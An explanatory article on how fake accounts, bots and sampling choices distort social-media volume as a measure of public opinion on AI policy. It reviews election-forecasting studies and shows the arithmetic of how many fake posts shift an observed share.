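# Fake accounts and social-media volume as a measure of public opinion on AI policy

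## What social-media volume measures and where fake accounts enter

Social-media volume is the number of posts, accounts or reactions on a subject in a given period. Analysts like it because it is cheap and arrives by the hour, whereas a good survey costs more and can take weeks. When a subject has two sides, analysts usually compare their volumes. If 300 of 400 posts about a bill support it, supporters have a 75% *share of volume*. Some analysts treat that share as an estimate of current public opinion. This is a form of *nowcasting*, estimating the present state of something, such as voting intention, before official or survey figures exist.

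The idea of measuring public opinion by social-media volume came out of election research. A much-cited 2010 article reported that the number of tweets naming each German party had matched the result of the 2009 federal election. Weber and Mejova (2016) noted that attempts to replicate this finding elsewhere had failed, and asked how "one tweet, one vote" could work in a time of bots.

People now read posts about artificial intelligence as evidence of what the public wants done about regulation, catastrophic risk and AI companies' new data centres. Anyone who opens accounts under false names can add to the number of posts. Anyone deciding whether to trust that number therefore needs to know how badly fake accounts can distort it, and whether AI, which can write the posts, has made distorting it cheaper.

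### Who reads volume as opinion on AI policy

Data centres have produced the most explicit examples. In *The Infrastructure Divide*, Koyama, Chen and Saxena (2026) collected 798 posts and their 102,328 comments from the discussion site Reddit, and had a language model (an AI system that writes text on request) label each post for, against or neutral. Posts against data centres outnumbered posts in favour by 2.6 to 1 and drew 8.5 times as many comments. They offer these figures to local leaders, developers and policy makers as a "continuously updatable basis for prioritizing concerns". They argue that Reddit can stand in for wider discussion because weekly posts and Google searches for "data center" both climbed steeply from 2025. This is fair evidence that posts and searches track the same public attention, but the searches do not show which side the searcher is on.

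Security analysts also track social-media volume. The Soufan Center's *A Year of Monitoring* (2026) charts a year of posts about data centres, mainly on X and Reddit, and describes a surge from April 2026 that raised the usual level. The brief presents this alongside New York's statewide moratorium on the largest data centres and a Gallup poll in which seven in ten Americans opposed building data centres locally. The public-relations firm INK reported that "social conversations" about data centres grew by 157% between the last quarter of 2025 and the second quarter of 2026, while news coverage grew by 51%.

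Journalists tend to gauge public reaction without numbers. In September 2026, Jacob Coxon, a former researcher at the AI company Anthropic, warned that AI might kill everyone. Gilmour (2026), in *Ex-Anthropic Researcher’s Apocalyptic Warning That AI May ‘Kill Us All’ Sends Chills*, an article for the news site Mediaite, called the response "an unusually broad wave of reaction". The people reacting were pundits, politicians, investors and media personalities, so they spanned a range of political views but not of social groups.

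Counts can also point the other way. Free Systems' *Memes > Doom*, a newsletter analysis of about 25,000 TikTok and YouTube videos from 2026, found that videos embracing AI outnumbered videos resisting it by roughly 3 to 1, and called such content a "leading indicator" of opinion. *Public trust in generative artificial intelligence in China* (2026) narrowed 595,403 posts to the 151,083 that were about AI's effects on society and had a usable stance label. Of the posts on long-term and existential risk, 62.2% were negative, while posts on governance and regulation were mostly neutral or informational. A reader could therefore conclude that the public is hostile to AI or that it embraces AI, depending on the platform and the question.

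### From an opinion to a count

Suppose a seventy-year-old woman in Ohio objects to a data centre proposed near her town. Several things have to happen before her opinion appears in a chart of social-media volume.

A person's opinion can add to a platform's volume only if they use the platform. Pew Research Center surveyed 5,511 US adults in the first half of 2026 and found that 18% ever use X. The figure was 31% among adults under 30 and 7% among those 65 and over. Men were more likely to use it than women (23% against 14%), while Republicans and Democrats used it at almost the same rate.

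To be counted, a person also has to post, and most users do not. *How Americans Navigate Politics on TikTok, X, Facebook and Instagram*, from Pew Research Center, reports that 65% of X users said they never post there and 24% said they post at least a little about politics. Since 18% of adults use X, about 4 adults in 100 post about politics there. This estimate is rough because the two surveys are about two years apart, but no plausible correction would turn it into a majority. Other people have no opinion to post. When Pew Research Center (2026) asked 8,512 adults about data centres in January 2026, about a quarter had not heard of them. Unlike a survey, a count of posts cannot record that answer.

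How often the woman in Ohio posts matters as much as whether she posts, because a survey counts each person once, while volume counts every post. Pew Research Center (2022) studied the tweets of a representative sample of American users from May 2020 to May 2021. People aged 50 and over made up 24% of the users and wrote nearly 80% of the political tweets. Few people in her age group used the platform, but those who did tweeted about politics unusually often.

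*Shifts in U.S. Social Media Use, 2020–2024* (Törnberg, 2026) uses a national election survey to compare the people who have accounts with the people who write the posts. Americans who feel warmest towards their own party and coldest towards the other post most about politics. Posting on X and on Facebook fell by nearly half between 2020 and 2024, and most of the people who stopped posting on X were not Republicans. In 2020 the posts on X came from Democratic voters by a margin of about 56 percentage points. By 2024 Republican voters had a modest lead, a swing of about 73 points, while the national popular vote moved by about six. The 73-point figure is approximate because Törnberg estimated monthly counts from people's own reports of how often they post. Even a swing half that size would hide any real change in opinion that an analyst hoped to detect from the volume of posts.

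The platform's ranking software then decides which posts each user sees first. If the woman's post is calm and specific, it may be at a disadvantage. *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* (2026) reviews audits of X in which researchers found that the ranked timeline favours emotionally charged and toxic posts, and amplifies divisive ones that users say they do not want. In a 2023 field experiment, reported in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned active American users to a ranked or chronological feed for seven weeks. Moving people onto the ranked feed increased their engagement, such as likes, shares and comments, and shifted their political opinions in a conservative direction. According to Nature Asia's summary of the feed analysis, the ranked feed held more conservative and activist posts and fewer from traditional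 news outlets. Ranking therefore affects engagement counts directly, and post counts indirectly through what people see and answer.

Counting posts and counting engagement can give very different results. *The Structure of Participation and Attention in Arabic-Language Hezbollah Discourse on X* (2026) covers 8,148 accounts and 15,767 posts on one narrow subject. The top 1% of accounts by engagement, 81 accounts, received 61.5% of all engagement. Among Reddit posts opposing data centres, Koyama and colleagues found that water and power scarcity was the largest theme by number of posts (42.8%). That theme was nearly absent from the posts with the most engagement, where the five leading phrases came from three news stories, including Senator Bernie Sanders's call for a pause in construction.

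A search for "data center" misses a post saying that "the thing out by the highway will drain our wells". Koyama and colleagues searched for six phrases covering American and British spellings and synonyms such as "server farms", and added posts from four Reddit communities with matching names. This produced 1,257 posts, of which they dropped more than a third, including posts about gaming, short posts with little engagement and posts without comments. Ferrara, in *Bots, elections, and social media*, describes collecting tweets on the 2016 US presidential election with 23 terms, of which five were for Donald Trump, four for Hillary Clinton and the rest for the debates. Even a carefully chosen list of terms includes some people and leaves out others, and an unbalanced list skews the share of volume before anyone has labelled a post.

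Labelling also introduces bias. Under one of Koyama and colleagues' rules, a post that reports the rejection of a data centre counts as opposition, whatever its writer thinks of the news. Their language model's agreement with the human reviewers was 0.66, and the reviewers' agreement with each other was 0.79, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Free Systems counted videos that show off AI-made effects as "adopting" AI, and such clips and memes made up 43% of the adopting content, weighted by views. A reader rightly objected in a comment under the article that "views aren't endorsement". A clip of dancing pandas is weak evidence of whether its maker, or the two million people who watched it, would want AI regulated.

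Finally, the result depends on the choice of denominator. In the Reddit data, 31% of all posts oppose data centres (246 of 798), as do 72% of posts that take a stance (246 of 342). About 90% of the comments under posts with a stance are under an opposing one, though some of those comments may disagree with the post. The 72% figure is close to Gallup's seven in ten, but this is not enough to show that the method works, because the same posts also yield 31% and 90%.

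All this assumes that the analyst can get the posts. Koyama and colleagues used Reddit because it was the only platform where they could collect posts in bulk, so their data would miss the woman in Ohio if she complained on Facebook. They acknowledge that they cannot separate the habits of Reddit's users from broader public opinion.

### Bots, fake personas and real campaigns

The word "bot" covers too much in ordinary use, and three examples help to separate what it runs together.

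A *social bot* is a social-media account run wholly or partly by software. Some social bots deceive nobody, such as a weather service's account that posts the temperature in Chicago every hour and is labeled as automated in its profile. Such an account can still distort a count of posts containing "heat" if the analyst forgets to exclude it.

A worker runs ten accounts under ten invented identities and, on a client's instructions, uses all of them to praise a bill. These are *coordinated inauthentic accounts*, which hide who runs them and act together on behalf of one operator, the person or organisation behind the group. They are not bots, because a person does the posting, but if a program ran the same ten personas they would be social bots as well. In a count of accounts, they look like ten citizens. The *fake share* is the fraction of the counted volume that comes from such accounts.

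Suppose an artists' group asks its members to post against AI-generated art on the same Tuesday with the same hashtag, and four hundred do. The posts are coordinated and arrive in a burst, as fake ones often do, but each comes from a person who openly holds the view, so none are fake. Even so, that Tuesday's volume overstates how many people care, compared with an ordinary Monday's. Free Systems describes a real TikTok community that works somewhat like this, with tags such as #noAI, shared rituals and joint requests to take AI content down.

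*Astroturfing* means making a paid or directed campaign look like spontaneous support from ordinary people. The worker with ten personas is astroturfing, and so is someone who pays real people to pose as spontaneous supporters. Semafor's *Paid actors, AI writing* describes political videos in which actors are paid small fees to read nearly identical scripts while posing as ordinary people giving the news. The motive seems to be clicks more than persuasion, but an analyst counting the videos would still be misled, and a tool built to spot automated accounts would miss them.

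### Where the fakes get in

The simplest way fake accounts affect volume is by posting. Each fake post that contains the search terms adds one to the total and one to the count for the side it supports. In April 2026, The Star's *Hundreds of fake pro-Trump avatars emerge on social media* (2026) reported on computer-generated people who speak to the camera in support of Donald Trump and whose clips appear in feeds alongside those of human creators. One, with more than 51,000 followers on TikTok, spoke with a heavy foreign accent in her first two posts on 15 January and with an American accent the next day. A keyword search would not detect the change, though a person who watched the clips might.

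Fake accounts also repost and like what others have written. If an analyst counts reposts, each one adds as much to the volume as a new post. If the analyst counts only original posts, fake reactions can still matter because the platform's ranking may show a post with many reactions to more people. They can also affect which posts pass the analyst's filters. Under a rule like the one in the Reddit study, which discards posts without comments, a single fake comment can keep a post in the count.

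Fake accounts are hardest to correct for when real people spread their posts. Among the most active accounts tweeting about the 2016 election, Ferrara found that humans replied to other humans far more than to bots, but retweeted bots and humans at about the same rate. Trump himself reposted the avatar with the changing accent. During a disinformation campaign against Emmanuel Macron in the 2017 French election, spikes in bot posts often came slightly before spikes in human ones, which Ferrara takes as a sign that bots can set off cascades. The timing is weak evidence by itself, since bots may simply have reacted faster than people to the same leaked material, and the classifier that told them apart was right only a little over 80% of the time. The retweeting result is firmer because it concerns what people did with posts they had already seen.

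Real news produces the same pattern. In May 2026 the congresswoman Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez met residents of Georgia who blamed a Meta data centre for fouling their water, and days later she brought a jar of brown water to a hearing. The Soufan Center found one of the year's large clusters of posts around that story, and observed that each new incident was setting off more secondary posting than similar incidents had earlier in the year. Such a wave can occur without fake accounts. But if fake accounts had started one, an analyst who deleted them all would still be counting sincere posts from the people they had provoked.

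## Check volume against election results

Elections offer the best test of social-media volume because officials count millions of people's choices on a known date. An analyst can then compare each side's share of volume with its share of the vote. Debates about AI rarely end in a public vote. A legislature may pass or reject a bill, but nobody counts how many citizens wanted it. If volume fails to match election results, an analyst has little reason to trust it as a measure of public opinion on AI policy.

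Researchers usually score these tests by the *mean absolute error*, which is the average gap between estimate and result across parties, regardless of whether each estimate was too high or too low. An estimate that misses three parties by 3, 1 and 2 points has a mean absolute error of 2 points.

### The German election of 2009

Tumasjan, Sprenger and colleagues (2010), in *Predicting Elections with Twitter*, collected 104,003 tweets posted from 13 August to 19 September 2009, ending eight days before the German federal election. Each tweet named one of six parties in parliament or a well-known politician from one of them. To compare volume with votes, they counted the tweets that named each party, regardless of what the tweets said, so an insult to the Social Democrats added as much to that party's share of volume as a promise to vote for it.

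The parties ranked in the same order by mentions as by votes. The mean absolute error was 1.65 points, close to that of the last polls from six polling institutes, and the team concluded that Twitter was a "valid real-time indicator of political sentiment". The result surprised them because 4% of the users had written more than 40% of the messages. On a Canadian political message board in 2005, where a few users also dominated, message counts had ranked the two largest parties in the wrong order. The team suggested that Twitter had enough participants to dilute the influence of its heaviest users.

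Jungherr, Jürgens and Schoen (2011), in *Why the Pirate Party Won the German Election of 2009*, repeated the exercise with tweets they had collected themselves. For the same six parties and the same dates their error was 1.51 points, so they had reproduced the finding. Then they added a seventh party, the Pirates, which had a large following online and no seats in parliament. Their figures, as percentages of the seven parties' total, were:

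| Party | Votes | Mentions on Twitter |
|---|---|---|
| CDU (Christian Democrats) | 28.4 | 18.6 |
| SPD (Social Democrats) | 24.0 | 14.7 |
| FDP (Liberals) | 15.2 | 11.2 |
| Die Linke (The Left) | 12.4 | 8.3 |
| Grüne (Greens) | 11.1 | 9.3 |
| CSU (the CDU's Bavarian sister party) | 6.8 | 3.0 |
| Piraten (Pirates) | 2.1 | 34.8 |

The error rose to more than 9 points. The sample of tweets may have favoured the Pirates a little, because it included the messages of anyone who had used a word from a list containing "petition" and "zensursula", a mocking name for the minister behind a plan to block websites. But half the Pirates' share of mentions would still have been eight times their share of the vote.

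Tumasjan and colleagues could have replied that everybody knew the Pirates would not enter parliament. Jungherr and colleagues anticipated this reply and argued that people knew it largely from opinion polls, and that a method that relies on polls to decide which parties to count is not an independent way of predicting elections.

The choice of days mattered too, though less. Counting up to election day instead of stopping on 19 September raised the error from 1.51 to 2.13 points. With the end date fixed, the error grew each time the start date was moved later, and a count of the last three days alone had an error of 3.34 points. In this case the latest tweets were the worst guide to how people would vote, though a forecaster would expect them to be the best.

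### Tone of tweets against polls

In *From Tweets to Polls*, O'Connor, Balasubramanyan and colleagues tested whether the tone of tweets rises and falls with public opinion. They measured how often positive and negative words appeared in tweets on a subject in 2008 and 2009, and compared the results with surveys of consumer confidence and political opinion. For consumer confidence, they used tweets containing the word "jobs". The correlation varied by dataset but reached 80% in several cases. The team used a billion messages, but one member, Noah Smith, cautioned in *Carnegie Mellon study of Twitter sentiments yields results similar to public opinion* (2010) that the tools were crude.

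This is weaker evidence than a match with votes. Two series that both drift in one direction for a year will correlate strongly even if their weekly movements are unrelated, and the team described what they had captured as large-scale trends. The success also did not carry over easily to elections. According to Research Live's *Twitter data mirrors opinion poll results, study finds*, the researchers could match presidential approval but did not know how to include candidates' names in a model of voting intention. An approval question concerns one person, but in an election, a tweet that mocks one candidate may come from a supporter of the other or from someone who won't vote.

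Many similar studies followed. Gayo-Avello (2013), reviewing the Twitter forecasts, attributed their popularity mostly to convenience: tweets were short, one service carried nearly all of them, and researchers could collect them easily. Most of the studies that reported a match found it after the election. Jungherr, Schoen and colleagues (2016) made this criticism in *Digital Trace Data in the Study of Public Opinion*, citing Gayo-Avello's review among others. An analyst who already knows the result and has six date ranges, three lists of parties and four ways of counting can produce 72 "forecasts", and needs only one to come close.

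### Attention is not support

Jungherr and colleagues then tested several of these ways of counting on the German election of 2013. They bought tweets from a data vendor and kept the 1,390,571 messages from users who had set Twitter to German. For 1 July to 22 September, election day, they counted mentions of eight parties, including the Pirates and the AfD, a new party opposed to the euro. They also isolated positive mentions in three ways: by reading a sample of tweets, by software, and by counting hashtags such as "#cdu+", which German users added to show approval. The mean absolute errors were:

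| Estimate of the 2013 result | Error in points |
|---|---|
| Opinion polls | 1.07 |
| The 2009 result, repeated | 3.58 |
| Mentions of the party's name | 7.36 |
| Hashtags naming the party | 9.68 |
| Positive mentions, read by people | 13.08 |
| Positive mentions, estimated by software | 14.79 |
| Positive mentions, by "+" hashtag | 16.77 |

The rows are not perfectly comparable, since the polls treated the CDU and CSU as one party and the AfD had not stood in 2009, but the gaps are much too large for that to matter. Using the previous election result as the forecast would have been more accurate than any of the tweet counts.

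Counting only positive mentions made the estimate worse. Supporters of the AfD and the Pirates campaigned on Twitter, and the two parties together received 78% of the "+" hashtags but 7% of the votes. The AfD also received about as many "−" hashtags (24,929) as "+" ones (24,845), so its total volume reflected opposition as well as support.

The Liberals, by contrast, had a share of mentions more than three times their share of the vote, and they fell out of parliament. The researchers attributed the excess mentions to press attention after the party did badly in the Bavarian state election shortly before the national vote. On a median day 434 tweets named the Liberals, and on their busiest day 18,465 did, while opinion polls moved only mildly over the summer.

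Jungherr and colleagues concluded from this that mentions measure attention to politics. Attention sometimes coincides with support, as among the six established parties in 2009, and sometimes with a scandal. Earlier studies had checked whether mentions matched votes or polls, but not whether they matched something else better. Mentions of an AI bill would be ambiguous in the same way, since a week of bad headlines would increase them whether readers were coming to like the bill or hate it.

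In *Perils and Challenges of Social Media and Election Manipulation Analysis*, Deb, Luceri and colleagues (2019) tested whether tweets could show how many people voted in the 2018 US midterm elections, an easier question than whom they voted for. They collected 249,106 tweets with the hashtag #ivoted on election day and compared each state's total with its votes cast. The two agreed well in 47 of 50 states, though much of that agreement probably reflects population, since larger states tend to have both more votes and more tweets. The discrepancy was statistically significant in New York and Texas, which an analyst looking for fraud might have taken as evidence of it. The researchers found only a few anecdotal complaints of fraud or suppression, and suggested that popular candidates such as Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez and Beto O'Rourke had prompted more of their supporters to tweet.

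### Polls run on Twitter

A Twitter poll avoids confusing attention with support, because everyone who votes in it picks a candidate. *Analyzing and Estimating Support for U.S. Presidential Candidates in Twitter Polls* (Scarano, Vasudevan and colleagues, 2024) covers 1,753 such polls from the 2016 and 2020 presidential campaigns, with about a million votes in all. Some polls asked users whom they would vote for, and others asked who would win.

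The median Twitter poll gave Trump 59% in 2016 and 60% in 2020. In 2020 he won just under 48% of the votes cast for the two main candidates, so the median poll was about 12 points too high. The gap with conventional polls was larger, at 17 points, but it exaggerates the lean because conventional polls left room for undecided voters and most Twitter polls offered only two names. The 15% of Twitter polls with the most votes in 2020 were further off, with a median of 86% for Trump. Polls gathered votes as people retweeted them, and the people who retweeted them leaned further right than the people who wrote them.

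The people who created the polls were disproportionately men and leaned right. The study's abstract describes them as older, but in its results the share under 30 was almost three times the share among voters in exit polls, which survey people leaving polling stations. The researchers used software to infer these traits from names, photographs and the accounts each person followed. A human checker agreed with the software 88% to 93% of the time, but the checker saw the software's answer first, which tends to raise agreement.

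### Correcting a poll by poststratification

Polls with such a strong lean can still be useful if the analyst knows who answered. *Poststratification* means estimating support separately within each group of people, then averaging the groups according to their share of the electorate instead of their share of the respondents. If group *g* makes up a fraction *w<sub>g</sub>* of the electorate and a fraction *m<sub>g</sub>* of its members support a candidate, then:

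estimated support = *w*<sub>1</sub>*m*<sub>1</sub> + *w*<sub>2</sub>*m*<sub>2</sub> + …

Suppose 1,000 people answer a poll between candidates A and B. Of the 800 Republicans, 90% choose A, and of the 200 Democrats, 10% do. Candidate A receives 720 + 20 = 740 votes, or 74%. If the electorate is in fact half Republican and half Democratic, reweighting the same answers gives a corrected estimate of 0.5 × 90% + 0.5 × 10% = 50%.

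Votes in a Twitter poll are anonymous, so nobody outside the company can look up how Republicans voted. Scarano and colleagues estimated this with *regression*, which measures how one quantity changes with others. They treated the people who retweeted or liked a poll as stand-ins for its voters, and compared polls whose audiences differed. For example, if candidate A averages 74% in polls with an 80% Republican audience and 42% in polls with a 40% Republican audience, each additional 10 points of Republicans goes with 8 more points for A. An audience that was half Republican should then give A 50%. The real model used gender, age, political side and type of state. For 2020, it estimated that an all-Republican audience gave Trump 38 points more than an otherwise identical audience of moderates.

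They then replaced the Twitter audience with the mix of voters recorded in exit polls. The corrected estimates missed the result by 0.9 points in 2016 and 1.9 points in 2020. In the method's favour, they never used the election result in the regression, and the error stayed between 1 and 4 points across a wide range of minimum vote counts for including a poll. But the error rose sharply when fewer than about a hundred polls remained.

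The result is not a forecast, because the weights came from exit polls of the same election, which are not available beforehand. The share of voters who were conservative, as recorded in an exit poll, also already indicates much of the outcome. The estimates for individual groups, such as women or people over 40, were off by 8 to 10 points on average. Some of that error may come from faults in the exit polls, or from software and pollsters defining "moderate" differently. But the total may be accurate partly because errors happened to cancel, and a forecaster cannot count on that happening again.

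### The US election of 2024

The same group ran the correction during the next presidential campaign. *X Polls Skew Political Realities of US Presidential Elections* (Grabowicz, 2024) reported in September that more than a thousand polls on X gave Trump an average of 72% to Kamala Harris's 28%. One poll by Elon Musk, the owner of X, drew over 5 million votes and gave Trump 73.2%. That overstated Trump's support by more than 20 points, whereas chance alone would shift the result of a random sample of that size by a few hundredths of a point.

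On election day, UMass Amherst's *Can public support for US presidential candidates be accurately estimated* (2024) described corrected support as hovering around 50% for each candidate. In a later version, *Can election results be predicted by correcting biases in social polls*, Grabowicz gives 52% to 48% for Trump and calls this more accurate than traditional polls. According to a footnote, Grabowicz added the paragraph with this estimate after the vote. Trump led 51.7% to 48.3% in the votes counted by 7 November, but the final two-candidate split was closer to 51 to 49, which leaves an error of about one point.

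The correction clearly removed most of a 20-point bias, which is a real achievement. Its precision is harder to judge, because the race was so close that guessing an even split would also have been nearly right.

*The 2024 US Presidential Election PoSSUM Poll* (Cerina and Duch, 2024) uses language models to infer social-media users' survey answers from their posts, so it samples people instead of counting messages. At the end of September it reported Trump at 47% and Harris at 46% for August, and Trump at 47% and Harris at 48% for early September. These figures were close to other polls at the time. The November result is not a direct test of their accuracy, because voters had two months to change their minds.

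### What fake accounts add to these errors

Most of the errors so far would occur even on a platform with no fake accounts. The Pirates' supporters were more active online than other Germans, the Liberals were in the news for losing, and Trump's supporters were keener on Twitter polls than Biden's. The layout of a poll can also matter, since candidates nearer the top of the list received more votes in polls with three or four options.

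Fake accounts did reach the Twitter polls. Scarano and colleagues used a classifier that estimates how likely an account is to be automated, and it flagged 17% of the accounts that retweeted election polls and 4% of those that wrote them. The share of bots in a poll's audience had no statistically significant relation to the poll's result in either year. This doesn't rule out an effect from bought votes, because the analysis covered only accounts that had retweeted or liked a poll, and an account can vote without doing either.

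In *Election Polls on Social Media*, Scarano, Vasudevan and colleagues (2025) looked for purchased votes separately, using experiments on Twitter and interviews with poll authors. They found that the public vote count could differ from the count that only the poll's author could see, and they tentatively attribute the gap to purchased votes. Grabowicz was firmer in Dolan (2024), *Twitter polls exhibit large pro-Trump bias*, saying that the company recognised the purchased votes and removed them from the private count but not the public one. If so, an outside analyst would be working with the inflated count. Scarano and colleagues also found more questionable votes and more bots before election day than after it. This would be expected if someone were trying to influence voters, but real partisans also lose interest after an election.

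Poststratification does not reliably remove such votes. If 200 fake votes for A are added to the earlier example and the analyst's software classes them as Republicans, support for A in that group rises from 90% to 92% and the corrected estimate moves from 50% to 51%. If it classes them as Democrats, support for A in that small group rises from 10% to 55% and the estimate moves to 72.5%. Weighting corrects for having too many people from one group, but it assumes that everyone in the group belongs there.

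Fake activity is also harder to correct for than ordinary bias because operators can buy much more or less of it from one election to the next, whereas bias from a platform's users may be stable enough to estimate from past elections. The median Twitter poll leaned toward Trump by about the same amount in 2016 and 2020, so a forecaster might have planned to subtract 12 points in 2024. That would have lowered Trump's average from 72% to 60%, still about 9 points too high. Grabowicz attributes the larger lean in 2024 to both fake votes and unrepresentative respondents, without separating the two.

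### What to fix before the vote

For a test to count, the forecaster must make the choices before knowing the result. The first is the list of parties and the rule that produced it, because leaving out one party cut an error from more than 9 points to 1.5. The search terms and the first and last day must also be set in advance. So must the unit of counting, because Deb and colleagues found that removing retweets changed their result significantly, though only in Texas.

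Anyone who removes suspected fake accounts should state the rule and the cut-off before the election. Scarano and colleagues used a bot score of 0.83 out of 1, the level at which the software flagged about as many accounts as a human reader did. That cut-off is reasonable, but a forecaster who could change it after the election could remove accounts until the estimate matched the result. Poststratification weights also have to come from something available before the election, such as the previous election's exit polls or a published turnout forecast.

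The forecaster should then publish the estimate as a number with a margin of error, on a dated page. "Around 50% each" is too vague to score. The forecaster should also compare the estimate with a simple baseline, such as the last election's result or an even split in a two-way race. In 2013, the previous election's result was a more accurate forecast than any of the Twitter measures.

One accurate forecast is weak evidence that a method works. Counting party mentions missed the German election results by 1.65 points in 2009 and by 7.36 points in 2013, when the count included two more parties. A forecaster should therefore announce in advance which elections the test will cover and report all of them, because publishing only the successes is another way of choosing after the result.

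## Calculate how many fake posts it takes to move the measure

The election tests mostly show how far volume strays from opinion when nobody is cheating. The direct effect of cheating is a matter of arithmetic. Suppose people write *N* genuine posts about a bill, and a fraction *s* of them support it. An operator then adds *F* fake posts, all in support. An analyst who cannot tell the posts apart counts *sN* + *F* supporting posts out of *N* + *F*:

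observed share = (*sN* + *F*) / (*N* + *F*)

To find how many fakes raise the observed share to a target *t*, set the right-hand side equal to *t* and multiply both sides by *N* + *F*. This gives *sN* + *F* = *tN* + *tF*. Moving every term with *F* to one side gives *F*(1 − *t*) = *N*(*t* − *s*), and therefore:

*F* = *N*(*t* − *s*) / (1 − *t*)

Suppose a bill would require safety tests for the largest AI models, and in one week people write 100,000 genuine posts that take a side, 40% of them in favour. Making opinion look evenly split would take 100,000 × 0.10 / 0.50 = 20,000 fake posts in favour. Making it look 60% in favour would take 100,000 × 0.20 / 0.40 = 50,000.

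| Observed support | Fake posts needed | Fake share of all posts |
|---|---|---|
| 45% | 9,091 | 8% |
| 50% | 20,000 | 17% |
| 60% | 50,000 | 33% |
| 70% | 100,000 | 50% |
| 80% | 200,000 | 67% |
| 90% | 500,000 | 83% |

The number of fake posts needed rises faster and faster because each one adds to the total as well as to the supporting side. Whether 20,000 posts are a serious obstacle depends on how much they cost.

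The fake share needed is (*t* − *s*) / (1 − *s*), which does not depend on *N*. A fake share of *f* raises the observed figure by *f*(1 − *s*). If 10% of posts are fake and all of them support one side, that side gains 6 points if it has 40% of the genuine posts and 1 point if it has 90%. The same fake share therefore helps a less popular side more. An analyst who can put limits on the fake share can use the same formula to put limits on the side's share of genuine posts.

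### Counting accounts instead of posts

Suppose 40,000 people wrote the 100,000 genuine posts, and 40% of them favour the bill. The operator's 20,000 posts come from 4,000 accounts that post five times each. If the analyst counts each account once, support is (16,000 + 4,000) / 44,000, or 45.5%. The campaign therefore raises measured support by about 5.5 points, compared with 10 points when the analyst counts posts. The operator would need 8,000 accounts to reach 50%.

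Counting accounts instead of posts protects the measure only if fake accounts post more often than real ones, which average 2.5 posts each in this example. If 20,000 fake accounts posted once each, support would be 50% by posts and 60% by accounts. Calculating both is useful because a large gap means that one side's accounts post more often than the other's, though frequent posters may be sincere.

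*Artificial Inflation* (2012) examined trending topics on Sina Weibo, a Chinese service similar to Twitter. It found that fraudulent accounts made up about 1% of the users but were associated with 49% of the retweets containing trending keywords.

Yang, Hui and Menczer, in *How Twitter Data Sampling Biases U.S. Voter Behavior Characterizations*, compared sampling by account with sampling by tweet, using about 60 million tweets from 3.5 million accounts around the 2018 US midterms. One sample gave every account an equal chance of selection, and another gave each account a chance proportional to its number of tweets. Over 65% of accounts in the sample weighted by tweets had posted more than a hundred political tweets, compared with 12% or less in the equal-chance sample and among people who had posted photographs of themselves with "I Voted" stickers. The sample weighted by tweets also had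 more accounts on the conservative side, whereas the equal-chance sample was spread fairly evenly.

However, counting accounts did not remove the fakes. By January 2019, the equal-chance sample had the highest proportion of accounts that were no longer accessible, which Yang and colleagues treat as a sign that Twitter had suspended them.

### Weighting posts by engagement

Another possibility is to weight each post by its likes, so that a post with no likes counts for nothing. Suppose the 100,000 genuine posts received a million likes, 40% of them on posts in favour. Twenty thousand fake posts with no likes would leave the measure at 40%. To move it to 50%, the operator would need 200,000 likes on posts in favour, by the same formula with likes in place of posts. Those likes can also be fake, and they can all go to one post. Weighting by engagement therefore changes what an operator has to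 buy, and may make it more expensive, but doesn't prevent manipulation.

Six networks that Twitter removed before the 2022 US midterms show how much the unit matters. The company had found technical signs linking three of them to Iran and three to China. DiResta, Cryst and colleagues (2022), in *Assessing Inauthentic Networks Commenting on the US Midterms*, analysed 705,864 tweets from the six:

| Network | Linked to | Accounts | Tweets | Tweets per account |
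|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10Votes | Iran | 5 | 5,832 | 1,166 |
| EvenPolitics | Iran | 37 | 109,410 | 2,957 |
| Follow Back Resistance | Iran | 16 | 24,579 | 1,536 |
| Florida Anti-Rubio | China | 3 | 396 | 132 |
| Conservative #LeadFromWithin | China | 22 | 255,604 | 11,618 |
| Pro-China | China | 1,872 | 310,043 | 166 |

Of these tweets, 592,333 (84%) received no likes. That figure somewhat overstates how poorly the tweets did, because the data include retweets, and a like on a retweet normally goes to the original post. Still, the most successful tweet drew only 31,303 engagements, and DiResta and colleagues concluded that real Americans dominated the conversations the networks had tried to enter.

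The pro-China network had the most accounts and tweets, but Follow Back Resistance probably received the most likes. Its 16 accounts, which mostly posed as American liberals, received 1,359,772 likes, while the #LeadFromWithin network posted ten times as many tweets and received 486,189. One Follow Back Resistance persona had 24,319 followers and several dozen tweets with more than 5,000 engagements each. An engagement-weighted measure would have given that persona a lot of weight and most of the six networks' posts almost no weight.

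Looking back at these networks in 2026, DiResta wrote in *Suddenly, Foreign Influence Research Is Good Again* that "evidence of effort is not evidence of impact". This is a sound rule for judging whether a campaign changed anyone's mind. But a campaign that persuades no one can still inflate a count of posts, because a tweet with no likes counts as much as a popular one.

Even so, the networks would have made little difference to a national count. The 60 million tweets about the 2018 midterms give a rough idea of its size. If all 705,864 of the networks' tweets had been about the election and on the same side, they would have made up a little over 1% of such a total and moved an even split by about half a point. But many were about other subjects, and the networks supported opposing sides.

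Likes and reposts need the same care as posts, because one account can react more than once. Toya, Sugano and colleagues (2026), in *Attentional DoS*, studied 4.43 billion reposts on X of Japanese-language posts that had drawn at least 1,000 reactions. Accounts reposted the same post more than once in only 0.2% of account-post pairs, but one account reposted the same post thousands of times. Later growth in a post's audience depended less on the number of repeats than on the reach of the accounts making them. Counting the distinct accounts that reacted, instead of the reactions, removes the inflation caused by repeats.

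### Narrow subjects and growth

The number of fakes needed is proportional to *N*, so the measure is easier to move on a subject with few posts. Suppose an analyst searches for the bill's official number and finds 2,000 posts a week that take a side, again with 40% in favour. An operator needs 400 fakes to raise support to 50%. With 2,000 fakes, the volume doubles and support reaches 70%.

One of the #LeadFromWithin accounts made more than 300 retweets a day for two months in 2022, or over 2,000 a week. An account that active could double the volume by itself, but it would add only one to a count of accounts.

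Small samples have the same weakness, even when the subject is large. In the Reddit study of data centres by Koyama and colleagues, 246 posts were opposed and 96 were in favour. Another 150 posts in favour, each with at least one comment to pass the study's filter, would have produced a tie.

Growth in the number of posts is easier to inflate than the share that support the bill. If the imagined bill drew 100,000 genuine posts last week and 100,000 this week, 20,000 fakes create 20% growth, even if they take no side. If a supporter buys those 20,000 posts and an opponent buys another 20,000, growth rises to 40%, but the share ends at 42.9%, close to the genuine 40%. Each extra fake post adds the same amount to growth but less and less to the share. Doubling the bill's volume takes 100,000 fakes, while doubling its share of support from 40% to 80% takes 200,000.

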